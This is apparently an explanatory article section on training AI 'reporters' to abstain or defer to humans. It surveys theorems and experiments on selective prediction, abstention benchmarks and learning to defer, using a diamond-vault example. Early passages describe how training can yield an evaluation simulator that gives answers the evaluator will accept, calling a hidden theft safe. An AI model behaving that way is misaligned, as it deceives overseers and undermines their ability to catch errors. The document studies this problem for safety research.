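Their theorem makes this precise for any evaluator, human or not. It assumes that the reporter is rewarded for matching the evaluator's best guess, and that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on at least one other distribution. It also assumes that the training method could return any reporter that performs optimally in training. Under these assumptions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", a generalisation of the human simulator, instead of an honest reporter.

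The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator will accept. On the training distributions, the same behaviour is best for both goals. A reporter that always pursues the second goal therefore performs optimally in training, and an indifferent method may return it. On the distribution where the evaluator is wrong, this reporter repeats the evaluator's mistakes.

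The theorem shows only that training may fail, not how likely failure is. It also simplifies the problem by assuming that the reporter and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the reporter can learn to predict, every reporter that performs optimally in training is dishonest. This holds for almost all environments in which the best behaviour depends on the facts and the reporter's answer affects only its reward.

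In both theorems, every answer is a value of the variable being asked about, such as "in the vault". Whether adding "I don't know" would change the results depends on how developers score it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstention earns 0.9 and a wrong answer earns 0. An honest reporter abstains when its credence in its best answer is below 90%, while an evaluation simulator abstains when it is less than 90% confident of the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator's verdict always matches the truth in training, the two probabilities are equal, so both reporters abstain on the same questions and earn the same reward.

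The original argument therefore still holds if the evaluator's mistakes outside training are predictable enough. In the hidden theft case, an evaluation simulator would predict with near certainty that a human would accept "yes", so it would answer "yes" rather than abstain. Allowing "I don't know" would help only where the simulator couldn't predict the evaluator's judgment.

The result gets worse if the evaluator can also answer "I don't know" and rewards the reporter for agreeing. Whenever the evaluator is unsure but the predictor is not, the rewarded answer differs from the best one, and the reporter can learn to predict when this happens. By the reasoning of the second theorem, every optimal reporter would then answer "I don't know" whenever the evaluator would. Leaving out the questions the evaluator is unsure about would avoid this, but the first theorem would still apply.

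Asking the reporter for credences wouldn't help either. Friedl and colleagues exclude credences from their model, and point out that the scoring rules that reward honest credences need the true outcome. When a theft is hidden, developers would have only the evaluator's verdict to use instead.

### Maths problems and political claims

The impossibility result concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internal activations. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods and others based on prompts, all without correct labels for the task itself. One experiment, which they call "impossible tasks", tested whether the methods were less confident about claims with no correct answer.

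The researchers mixed proposed solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They had another model rewrite the political claims to remove anything that could be objectively right or wrong. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, with no training beyond pretraining. Each method used the model to give every claim a truth score, without letting it reason in writing first. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, incorrect solutions very low, and political claims in the middle, where a threshold would make a reporter abstain.

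Many of the methods used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The main methods were as follows.

| Method | Where the truth score comes from |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | The model's own verdict on the claim |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | The model's verdict after seeing examples labelled with its own earlier guesses |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | A probe trained to give confident, opposite scores to a claim marked true and the same claim marked false |
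| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The direction in which the activations for such pairs differ most |
| Easy-to-hard | A probe trained on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers |
| Combinations | CCS trained with the easy labels as well, or weighted groups of 128 or 256 probes |

Canavan and colleagues measured two things. The first was AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. The second, relative confidence, compares the spread of the maths scores *G* with that of the political scores *P*:

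relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here Var is the variance and μ is the average score. The measure approaches 1 if the political scores all lie close to the average maths score, and equals 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8, but all had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two averages are equal, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores have two thirds the variance of the maths scores. A threshold that let a reporter answer most of the maths questions would then also let it call many political claims true or false.

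The methods failed in different ways. Bootstrapped prompting separated correct from incorrect solutions well but was overconfident about politics. CCS mostly separated maths from politics, and one group of PCA probes did poorly on the maths itself. A comparison probe, trained with correct labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for political claims, came much closer to the ideal pattern. The activations therefore contained enough information to treat the two kinds of claim differently, but the methods without those labels didn't reliably extract it.

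That supervised probe might have learned only to recognise political language. Maths and politics are easy to tell apart, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the test unrealistic. The experiment also covers only questions with no correct answer, so it doesn't show how the methods would handle a factual question that the model lacks the evidence to answer. The researchers did not test fine-tuning the whole model, and current models may do better.

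Another of their experiments bears more directly on human simulators. They used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added a line to each maths problem saying that a professor favoured one of two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. These methods had picked up the professor's opinion instead of the truth, even though no human had labelled the solutions.

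Across all their experiments, Canavan and colleagues found no method that performed reliably. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed in practice, because developers use these methods when they have no correct labels to test them against.

### Abstaining where the candidates disagree

El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy abstains wherever the candidate rules disagree. It avoids the impossibility theorem because the training method then favors some reporters over others that do equally well in training. The resulting reporter wouldn't be honest, since it would say "I don't know" about thefts that the predictor represents, but it wouldn't call those thefts safe.

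But the strategy can leave a system with no coverage at all. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this by accepting a small number of errors and looking at the new questions before deciding which to answer. Their learner receives correctly labelled training examples from a distribution *P* and unlabelled test examples from any other distribution *Q*. With high probability, it achieves:

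(share of questions from *P* on which it abstains) + (share of questions from *Q* that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε

A version of the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the test examples after seeing the training data and the learner's initial rule.

The Rejectron algorithm first finds a rule that fits the training labels. It then searches for a second rule that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test examples. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining test examples until it finds no more such rules.

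Suppose the first rule is a human simulator and a planner has proposed 1,000 new plans. If the direct translator fits the training data equally well but gives different answers on 200 of those plans, Rejectron can find the translator, or another rule that disagrees with the simulator on the same plans, and abstain on those 200 without determining which rule is right. Goldwasser and colleagues also tried a simple variant on handwriting. They trained a classifier on lower-case letters and then mixed in capitals, and the system abstained mostly on the capitals.

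The unlabelled examples are essential because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it until it makes up most of the test set. A system that decided when to abstain before seeing the test set would get every copy wrong, but Rejectron can detect that many test examples fall where the training data don't determine the answer. Overseers could easily supply unlabelled examples, since a planner produces plans in bulk and the method doesn't require anyone to understand them.

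The other requirements are harder to meet. The training labels must be correct, and the true answer must depend on the input in the same way in training and in use. It couldn't if the input were only the footage, because the same footage can appear whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen. The reporter would also have to read the predictor's activations.

The true rule must also belong to a known class of limited complexity. The VC dimension *d* measures this complexity as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With *n* training and *n* test examples, ε is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A linear probe that reads 8,000 activations has a VC dimension of 8,001, so reaching an ε of 10% would take about 800,000 training examples and as many test examples. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions.

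If no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee weakens quickly. When the best rule has an error rate of η, no method can in general guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is around 10% for η = 1%.

Even when all the requirements hold, the guarantee covers less than overseers might assume. It limits wrong answers as a share of all test questions, whereas selective risk counts them as a share of the questions answered. If a reporter answers only 2% of questions, an overall error rate of 1% allows half its answers to be wrong. The limit is also an average, so if the direct translator and the human simulator disagreed on only three of the 1,000 plans, the reporter could be wrong about all three and still stay within the limit. The planner might then choose one of those plans.

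The guarantee also doesn't put a fixed limit on how often the reporter abstains on new questions. Its abstention rate on them is at most its rate on *P* plus the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*. This distance ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap and the reporter may abstain on every new plan.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, express the same limit as a price. They charge 1 for an error and a fixed amount α for abstaining. Their method considers every rule that fits the training labels and chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst loss that any of those rules would imply on the test examples. They proved that:

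expected loss ≤ α × (total variation distance) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*) / *n*

With α = 0.1, a distance of 0.5, *d* = 10 and *n* = 10,000, the bound is about 0.08. At a distance of 1, it rises to about 0.13. A reporter that always abstains has a loss of exactly 0.1, so for plans entirely unlike those in training, the theorem does not guarantee a lower loss than constant abstention.

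## When honest abstention leaves overseers uninformed

A reporter that says "I don't know" to every question never makes an error, but its overseers learn nothing from it. It can still be honest, if it is never confident enough to answer. Developers can't detect this problem from error rates, so they also need to measure how much a reporter helps its overseers.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. It counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "I don't know" always passes, even if the model in some sense knows the answer. A model that replied "No comment" every time would get a perfect truthfulness score. The benchmark therefore also scores whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

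The best model, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on the share of truthful answers but not on the share that were both truthful and informative, so the gains in truthfulness came mostly from uninformative answers.

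### What a report is worth

Even an informative answer is useless to an overseer who would have made the same decision without it. Decision theorists measure the value of a report by how far it improves the decision:

value = (expected loss of the best decision without the report) − (expected loss of the best decision with it)

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans are dangerous and that, as before, the loss is 100 for approving a dangerous plan and 5 for blocking a safe one. Without a report, the overseer can't tell which 20 are dangerous. Approving everything loses 2,000 and blocking everything loses 4,900, so the overseer should approve everything. A perfect report would avoid that loss of 2,000.

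Two reporters might both be right whenever they answer but abstain on different plans. A selective reporter abstains on all 20 dangerous plans and on 10 safe ones. A random reporter abstains on 30 plans at random, of which 0.6 are dangerous on average. Both have 97% coverage and a selective risk of zero. But an abstention from the selective reporter raises the chance that the plan is dangerous from 2% to 67%, while one from the random reporter leaves it at 2%.

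| Reporter | Total loss if the overseer approves after "I don't know" | Total loss if the overseer blocks after "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 2,000 | 50 |
| Random | 60 | 147 |
| Always abstains | 2,000 | 4,900 |

The selective reporter never calls a plan unsafe, so all its value comes from its abstentions. An overseer gets a value of 1,950 by recognising the pattern and blocking the 30 plans the reporter abstains on, and nothing by approving them. The random reporter is worth almost as much, 1,940, but only because it correctly calls nearly all the dangerous plans unsafe. Its abstentions are worthless, so the overseer should treat those plans as if nobody had asked about them.

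Average coverage hides this difference, but developers could see it by measuring coverage separately on dangerous and safe plans. The selective reporter answers on none of the dangerous plans and 99% of the safe ones, while the random reporter answers on 97% of each. Developers would need test plans that they already know to be dangerous or safe, though, and a human simulator might abstain selectively on those plans and still call a hidden theft safe. Overseers who don't know which pattern applies need a default response to abstentions, and the right default depends on more than these losses.

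Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found a real case in which a model attempted about the right number of problems but misjudged which ones to attempt. They trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on a stronger model's explanations, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of maths problems, almost exactly the 81.8% that it could solve in at least one of five attempts. Yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, so it would have done slightly better by attempting every problem. Another version, rewarded for each correct decision, got 87.8% right.

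### Gaps in long plans

Overseers will often have many questions about a single plan. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and the reporter must say whether each one is safe. If it abstains on 2% of such questions, independently of one another, the chance that it answers all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If overseers block every plan with at least one "I don't know", they will block about 64% of plans, even though the reporter answers 98% of questions. To bring that down to 5%, the reporter could abstain on only about 0.1% of questions.

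This calculation depends heavily on the abstentions being independent. If they always occurred together, say because every step relied on the same unfamiliar machine, only 2% of plans would have gaps. Real plans probably fall in between.

Making the reporter guess would replace some of the gaps with errors. If half of its guesses were wrong, 1% of its answers would be errors, and about 39% of plans would contain at least one error that the overseer couldn't locate. The overseer can at least see where a gap is, and in this example 37% of plans have exactly one gap. An overseer who gets 49 answers and one "I don't know" has far less to investigate than one who gets a single "I don't know" about the whole plan.

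### How often an error-free learner must abstain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) works out how many abstentions a learner needs if it may never give a wrong answer. In the paper's model, an opponent can choose the hardest possible question each time. The learner either answers correctly or says "I don't know", and after each "I don't know" it is told the truth. The model doesn't need the assumption behind El-Yaniv and Wiener's coverage guarantee that new questions resemble the training examples, so it is a better fit for a planner that searches for unusual plans.

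For a finite set of candidate rules, the basic strategy is the same as El-Yaniv and Wiener's, which is to answer only if all the remaining candidates agree. Whenever the learner abstains, the true answer eliminates at least one candidate. With |*H*| candidates, it therefore abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times, or 9,999 times for 10,000 candidates.

That worst case can happen if exactly one of 10,000 plans is dangerous and each candidate rule picks out a different plan as the dangerous one. Until the learner finds the dangerous plan, any new plan could be it, so the learner might abstain on 9,999 safe plans in a row.

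Other sets of rules need far fewer abstentions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a learner must state how far each place on a map is from an unknown point. Each distance it learns puts the point on a circle, and three circles determine the point, so the learner abstains at most three times despite infinitely many candidates. Random outcomes make learning slower. To estimate, within an error ε and with probability 1 − δ, the chance that a randomly operated lock will open, the learner needs about (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) abstentions. Each abstention reveals only whether the lock opened on one occasion, so an error of five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 abstentions.

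They also show how to combine learners that each handle one part of a problem. The combined learner abstains whenever any of its parts does, as in the 50-step plan, so its maximum number of abstentions is the sum of the parts' maximums. If each of 50 parts abstains at most nine times, the combined learner abstains at most 450 times. Abstentions that are common at first therefore become rare, as long as the learner keeps finding out the truth.

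Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing a single mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions. Their learner has its candidate rules vote on each question. With 10,000 candidates, it gives the majority's answer if the minority has fewer than 100 votes, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 100 candidates, so it can abstain at most 100 times before a mistake. If it answers wrongly, fewer than 100 candidates survive, and it can finish without another mistake in fewer than 100 further abstentions, for a total below 200. Adjusting the cut-off as candidates are eliminated lowers the maximum number of abstentions to about √(2|*H*|), where |*H*| is the initial number of candidates, or 141 in this example.

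With *k* mistakes allowed, the general limit is (*k* + 1)|*H*|^(1/(*k*+1)). For 10,000 candidates, the figures are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum abstentions (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 141 |
| 2 | 65 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 13 | 0 |

The last row is zero because a learner that always follows the majority eliminates at least half of the candidates with each mistake. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to try every floor in turn, but someone with two can skip floors because they will still have an egg if the first one breaks.

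Whether overseers should accept this trade depends on the kind of mistake they allow. If only one of 10,000 plans is dangerous, a learner allowed one mistake never needs to abstain, because it can call every plan safe and be wrong only when it approves the dangerous one.

Another of their algorithms makes mistakes, but only false alarms. Suppose a plan is dangerous if it includes at least one hazardous step, and nobody knows which of 50 possible steps are hazardous. The learner calls a plan dangerous if it contains a step known to be hazardous or at least two steps of unknown status. If all the steps are known to be harmless, it calls the plan safe. If one step is unknown and the rest are known to be harmless, it abstains, and the true answer then reveals whether that step is hazardous. Each false alarm shows that at least two unknown steps are harmless, so the learner makes at most 25 mistakes,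 and its mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 50. A learner allowed no mistakes might have to abstain exponentially many times in the number of possible steps.

These results assume that the true rule is among the candidates and that the learner finds out the truth whenever it abstains. For a reporter, someone would have to investigate the plan or carry it out to learn the truth. If overseers can't do this, an abstention rules out no candidates, and the bounds offer no protection against a planner that keeps proposing plans the reporter can't judge.

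### Models that answer too much or too little

Most language models tend to answer questions when they should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Abstention was almost perfect on one set of questions about unknowable facts and almost absent on a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

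Newer models have not reliably fixed this. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 300 questions about features added to the game Minecraft after a cut-off date. On average, the models correctly abstained on 17.1% of the questions when they had no documents and on 56.4% after one search of an older copy of the game's wiki. When they could search up to twice more, the figure fell to 46.4%, while their accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. The paper found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it correctly abstained.

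Many of the failures were denials. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it wasn't a recognised item and would give none, though it exists in the game and gives four points. A reporter that does this might tell its overseers that a new kind of attack doesn't exist, which is much worse than saying it has no information about one.

A little training can change this behaviour a great deal. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3-4B on a single phone-call pricing problem that was missing the initial rate, teaching it to behave as it already did when a prompt told it to abstain on unanswerable questions. Ten training steps raised its rate of correct abstention from 47% to 86% across a varied test set, but also raised needless abstentions from zero to 3.2%. That is a good trade for single questions, but at that rate a reporter facing 50 independent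 questions per plan would abstain needlessly at least once in about 80% of plans.

Other training has increased abstention much more. Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align 3B, a model its developers fine-tuned for abstention, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also warns that this kind of fine-tuning can make a model either too cautious or too ready to answer.

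Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) moved models between these extremes in *Honesty over Accuracy* by changing the penalty for errors. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 95% for λ = 20.

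Stating the penalty in a prompt had almost no effect. The researchers told 11 leading models of the time that the penalty for an error would be up to 100 times the reward for a right answer. The models still typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and had error rates above 10%.

Training worked much better. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a small Qwen model trained with no penalty for errors got about 15% wrong. With an error penalty of λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at one stage of training before recovering to 10%. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. At that penalty, a model that answers every puzzle and gets 15% wrong earns an average of 0.85 − 20 × 0.15 = −2.15, while one that always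 abstains earns zero. Developers who set the penalty too high can therefore accidentally train a useless reporter that always abstains.

The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show what each reduction in errors cost. The model here was Qwen3.5-4B.

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

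Raising λ from 0 to 1 avoided about five errors for each right answer lost, but raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each error avoided. The second increase benefits overseers only if an error harms them more than seven times as much as a right answer helps them.

Ideally, one reporter would become more cautious when overseers told it the stakes were higher. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. That model's abstention rate varied by only eight percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately at each penalty. For now, overseers might need a different reporter for each level of risk.

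### Making an abstention more useful

A reporter can often answer part of a question. If it knows that the diamond has left the vault but not whether it is in a robber's pack or abroad, it should say so, because knowing the diamond is gone is enough for the overseer to block the plan. The benchmark AbstentionBench counts a partial answer like this as an abstention, so two models with the same score could give an overseer very different amounts of information.

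Ranges can help in the same way. With the losses used above, the overseer should block a plan if the probability of danger is over 4.8%. But a reporter with a penalty of 2 for abstaining will abstain whenever its probability is between 2% and 60%. Its "I don't know" could mean 3%, when the overseer should approve the plan, or 50%, when the overseer should block it. A range of 2–4% or 30–60% would be enough to decide, but 1–10% would not. Developers would have to reward ranges for being narrow as well as correct, since "between 0% and 100%" is always correct but no more useful than abstaining.

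Training a model to explain why it can't answer is harder than training it to abstain. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model to follow "I don't know" with an explanation of what was missing from the question. On unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that its explanation matched a reference. After training, it abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in their test and correctly explained the problem on 55.1%, up from 9.4% and 0.6%. Most of its ability to explain came from an earlier stage of training, in which it imitated worked examples. A version trained without the reward for explanations still explained the problem correctly on 50.2% of the questions.

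The model also abstained needlessly on 20.4% of answerable questions, or 36.2% when the researchers removed the penalty for doing so. But under that penalty, the model lost 1 point for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question and nothing for a wrong answer. Even a model with no idea of the answer would do better to guess, unless it thought the question was probably unanswerable. This teaches a model to say "I don't know" when a question is defective, but not when it simply doesn't know the answer. The method also needs a reference explanation of what is missing, which overseers can't write for plans they don't understand.

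Overseers can also ask again when a reporter abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues gave their λ = 1 model the same logic puzzles up to 64 times, stopping once it answered instead of abstaining. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, but wrong answers also became more common. An overseer who keeps asking until the reporter says "safe" or "unsafe" therefore loses some of the protection that abstention provided.

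The most useful addition may be to name the evidence that would settle the question, such as a weight sensor under the pedestal. How much this helps depends on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose the reporter puts the probability of danger at 30%. Blocking the plan then has an expected loss of 3.5, which a perfect sensor would reduce to zero. A sensor that gives the right reading 90% of the time, whether the plan is safe or dangerous, would reduce it only to 3.35. If that sensor signals danger, the overseer should block the plan, and if it doesn't, approving has a slightly lower expected loss than blocking. If checking the sensor adds a loss of more than 0.15, the overseer should block the plan without checking. A reporter that names a test should therefore also state how reliable it is.

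## Passing the question to a human: learning to defer

A reporter can defer instead of just abstaining, which means passing the question to a specific recipient, such as the overseer, an engineer or a stronger AI system. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, but the actual loss from deferring depends on how well the recipient answers.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which a system takes into account who will receive the cases it passes on. They imagine a model that screens for melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

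Their method minimises the loss of the whole system, which for each question is:

(1 − *s*) × (loss of the model's answer) + *s* × (loss of the human's answer)

Here *s* is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. Madras and colleagues proved that if the human's loss is the same on every question, learning to defer is equivalent to learning to abstain with a fixed penalty. Chow's rule is therefore the special case in which the human is equally reliable on every question.

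### The deferral rule

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the human's chance of being right is at least as high as the system's confidence in its own best answer. Both probabilities are for the question at hand, given the information available to the system. The human may have other evidence, but the system doesn't need access to it. It only needs an estimate of how often humans get such questions right.

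The table applies the rule to three invented questions. In the last column, using the human's time counts a tenth as much as an error, which is the same as lowering the human's chance of being right by ten percentage points.

| Question | Reporter's confidence | Human's chance of being right | Chow's rule (penalty 0.1) | Deferral rule | Deferral rule with time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond behind the fog? (The human can go and look.) | 70% | 95% | abstain | defer | defer |
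| Will this memory access corrupt the camera? | 70% | 55% | abstain | answer | answer |
| Did the vault door lock? | 93% | 99% | answer | defer | answer |

The reporter is equally unsure about the first two questions, but only the first is worth passing to the human. On the second, Chow's rule would withhold the reporter's answer even though it is better than the human's.

If some errors are worse than others, the reporter has to compare expected losses instead. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the losses are again 100 for a false "safe" and 5 for a false "unsafe". A human who approves every such plan is right 90% of the time, but deferring to that human has an expected loss of 10, while answering "unsafe" has an expected loss of 4.5.

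### Training the answer and the deferral together

Mozannar and Sontag train a single network with one output for each possible answer and one more for deferring. The network turns these outputs into shares that add up to 1, and the system takes the option with the largest share. Each training example includes the correct answer and the answer a human gave. The loss is:

−log(share of the correct answer) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

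The loss always pushes the network towards the correct answer, and also towards deferral if the human was right. Over many similar questions, the share the network gives to "defer" therefore grows with the human's accuracy.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, each answer's share approaches its probability divided by (1 + *h*), where *h* is the human's chance of being right. The share for deferring approaches *h*/(1 + *h*). For the diamond behind the fog, with *h* = 0.95 and a 70% probability of "yes", the shares are about 36% for "yes", 15% for "no" and 49% for "defer", so the network defers. For the memory access, they are about 45%, 19% and 35%, so it answers "yes". Because every share has the same denominator, choosing the largest one gives exactly the deferral rule.

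Developers could instead train one model to answer and another to predict human errors, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which this fails because the answering model is too simple. The data contain two groups, the model can only separate classes with a straight line, and the human is always right about the larger group. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. Joint training lets the model specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the human.

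The method needs correct answers that don't come from the human it is learning about. If developers use the overseers' own verdicts as the truth, the human is right in every training example, so the network learns that *h* is 1 and defers on everything. Adding a penalty for using human time would only reduce the method to Chow's rule. Developers could get better estimates by having a well-equipped team open the vault and comparing its findings with the answers of people who saw only the footage. They would still overestimate human accuracy on thefts that also fooled the team.

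### How people respond to a deferral

These methods usually estimate human accuracy from answers people gave when no AI was involved. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether people are as accurate when an AI passes them a question. They asked 198 participants to judge whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant saw 80 images on which an AI had deferred, chosen so that the AI's guess was right for half of them. The researchers varied the message shown with each image.

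With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. When the message said only that the AI had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the image was hard and concentrated more, but they didn't test this explanation.

Showing participants the AI's guess lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without a deferral message. On images the AI had got wrong, participants who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. The guess helped when it was right, but by less than it hurt when it was wrong, because people tended to agree with the AI on those images even without seeing its guess.

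The experiment also shows how far human accuracy can fall on deferred questions. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of a broader set of Serengeti images. The experiment's participants were different people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But a system that assumed humans were 96% accurate on its hardest images would defer far too readily. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data, other uses or people with more expertise.

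*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) supports the warning about guesses. In its five experiments, 3,132 participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI nearly eliminated participants' willingness to decline. Participants with access were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors reduced the effect but didn't remove it. An overseer who receives "I don't know, but probably safe" may therefore pay more attention to "safe" than to "I don't know".

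Guesses can still help if the system shows them selectively. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting risk before a trial. Participants first made their own estimate, and an algorithm showed its score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than their estimate. Their predictions were better than when they always saw the score. Overseers could copy the first step by recording their own judgement before asking for the reporter's credence.

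Abstaining can also make people less likely to act on real problems. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding predictions likely to be harmful, and telling the clinicians that the AI had abstained, reduced the overall damage from relying on bad advice. But the clinicians also left more conditions untreated. If overseers react the same way, they may take a deferral as a sign that nothing is wrong and approve plans they should have blocked.

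Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral methods pass a disproportionate share of rare cases to humans. On a set of chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images, three methods deferred about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the rare ones.

Pesenti and colleagues then had 226 people sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants got 72% of the smooth ones right when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. The same pattern appeared when most pictures were non-smooth. People probably expected a more even mix, so after a long run of identical answers they switched when they shouldn't have, though the researchers treat this explanation as tentative.

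Suppose 2% of plans are dangerous, and a reporter defers 45% of those but only 10% of plans overall. Then 9% of the deferred plans are dangerous. If the galaxy result held here, overseers would raise extra false alarms on the safe majority. But research on airport screening and mammography has found the opposite problem, in which people miss rare targets. Developers would have to test their own overseers to find out which error is more common.

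### When human time runs out

When human time is short, an AI has to answer some questions that a human would answer better. Bondi and colleagues capped the share of images the AI could defer, settling on 1%, and chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy under that cap. For about 100,000 images a month, they estimated that people would need at most 3 hours to check the deferred images, compared with 302 hours to check all of them. The 302-hour estimate seems to assume ten seconds per image. The paper also suggests one second for each easy image, which would reduce the time to check everything to about 33 hours.

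If every question takes a human equally long, the best use of limited time is to defer the questions where the human's chance of being right most exceeds the reporter's confidence. Among the invented questions above, deferring the one about the diamond behind the fog gains 25 percentage points, and deferring the one about the door gains 6. Deferring the one about the memory access loses 15, even though the reporter is as unsure about it as about the diamond. A reporter that sent humans its least confident answers would therefore waste much of their time.

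A system can also defer too often if the penalty for asking a human is set too low. In simulations with human experts who were always right, *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that the system passed every final answer to the human when the penalty was below 0.05. That is reasonable if the experts are perfect and available, but real overseers would face a queue and would probably become less accurate as they hurried through it.

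### When the overseer knows less than the reporter

Learning to defer was designed for recipients like the doctor, who can order more tests. An overseer usually questions a reporter because the overseer doesn't know the answer, so a reporter that defers may be passing the question to someone less informed. If the reporter is 60% confident that a plan is safe, and the overseer, who has only the footage, would do no better than a coin toss, deferring would produce a less reliable answer.

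Deferral also discards the reporter's information. *Should I stay or should I show?* points out that in the standard framework, either the model answers or the human does. A human who decides alone after a deferral doesn't use the reporter's 60%.

Passing the question on still helps if the human can add something. The clearest case is a test the reporter can't run, such as opening the vault or reading a sensor that isn't connected to the system. The human might also know something the predictor was never given, such as the owner's plan to move the diamond on Tuesday. If the question is ambiguous, as with the diamond whose atoms were replaced one by one, only the overseer can say what they meant by it.

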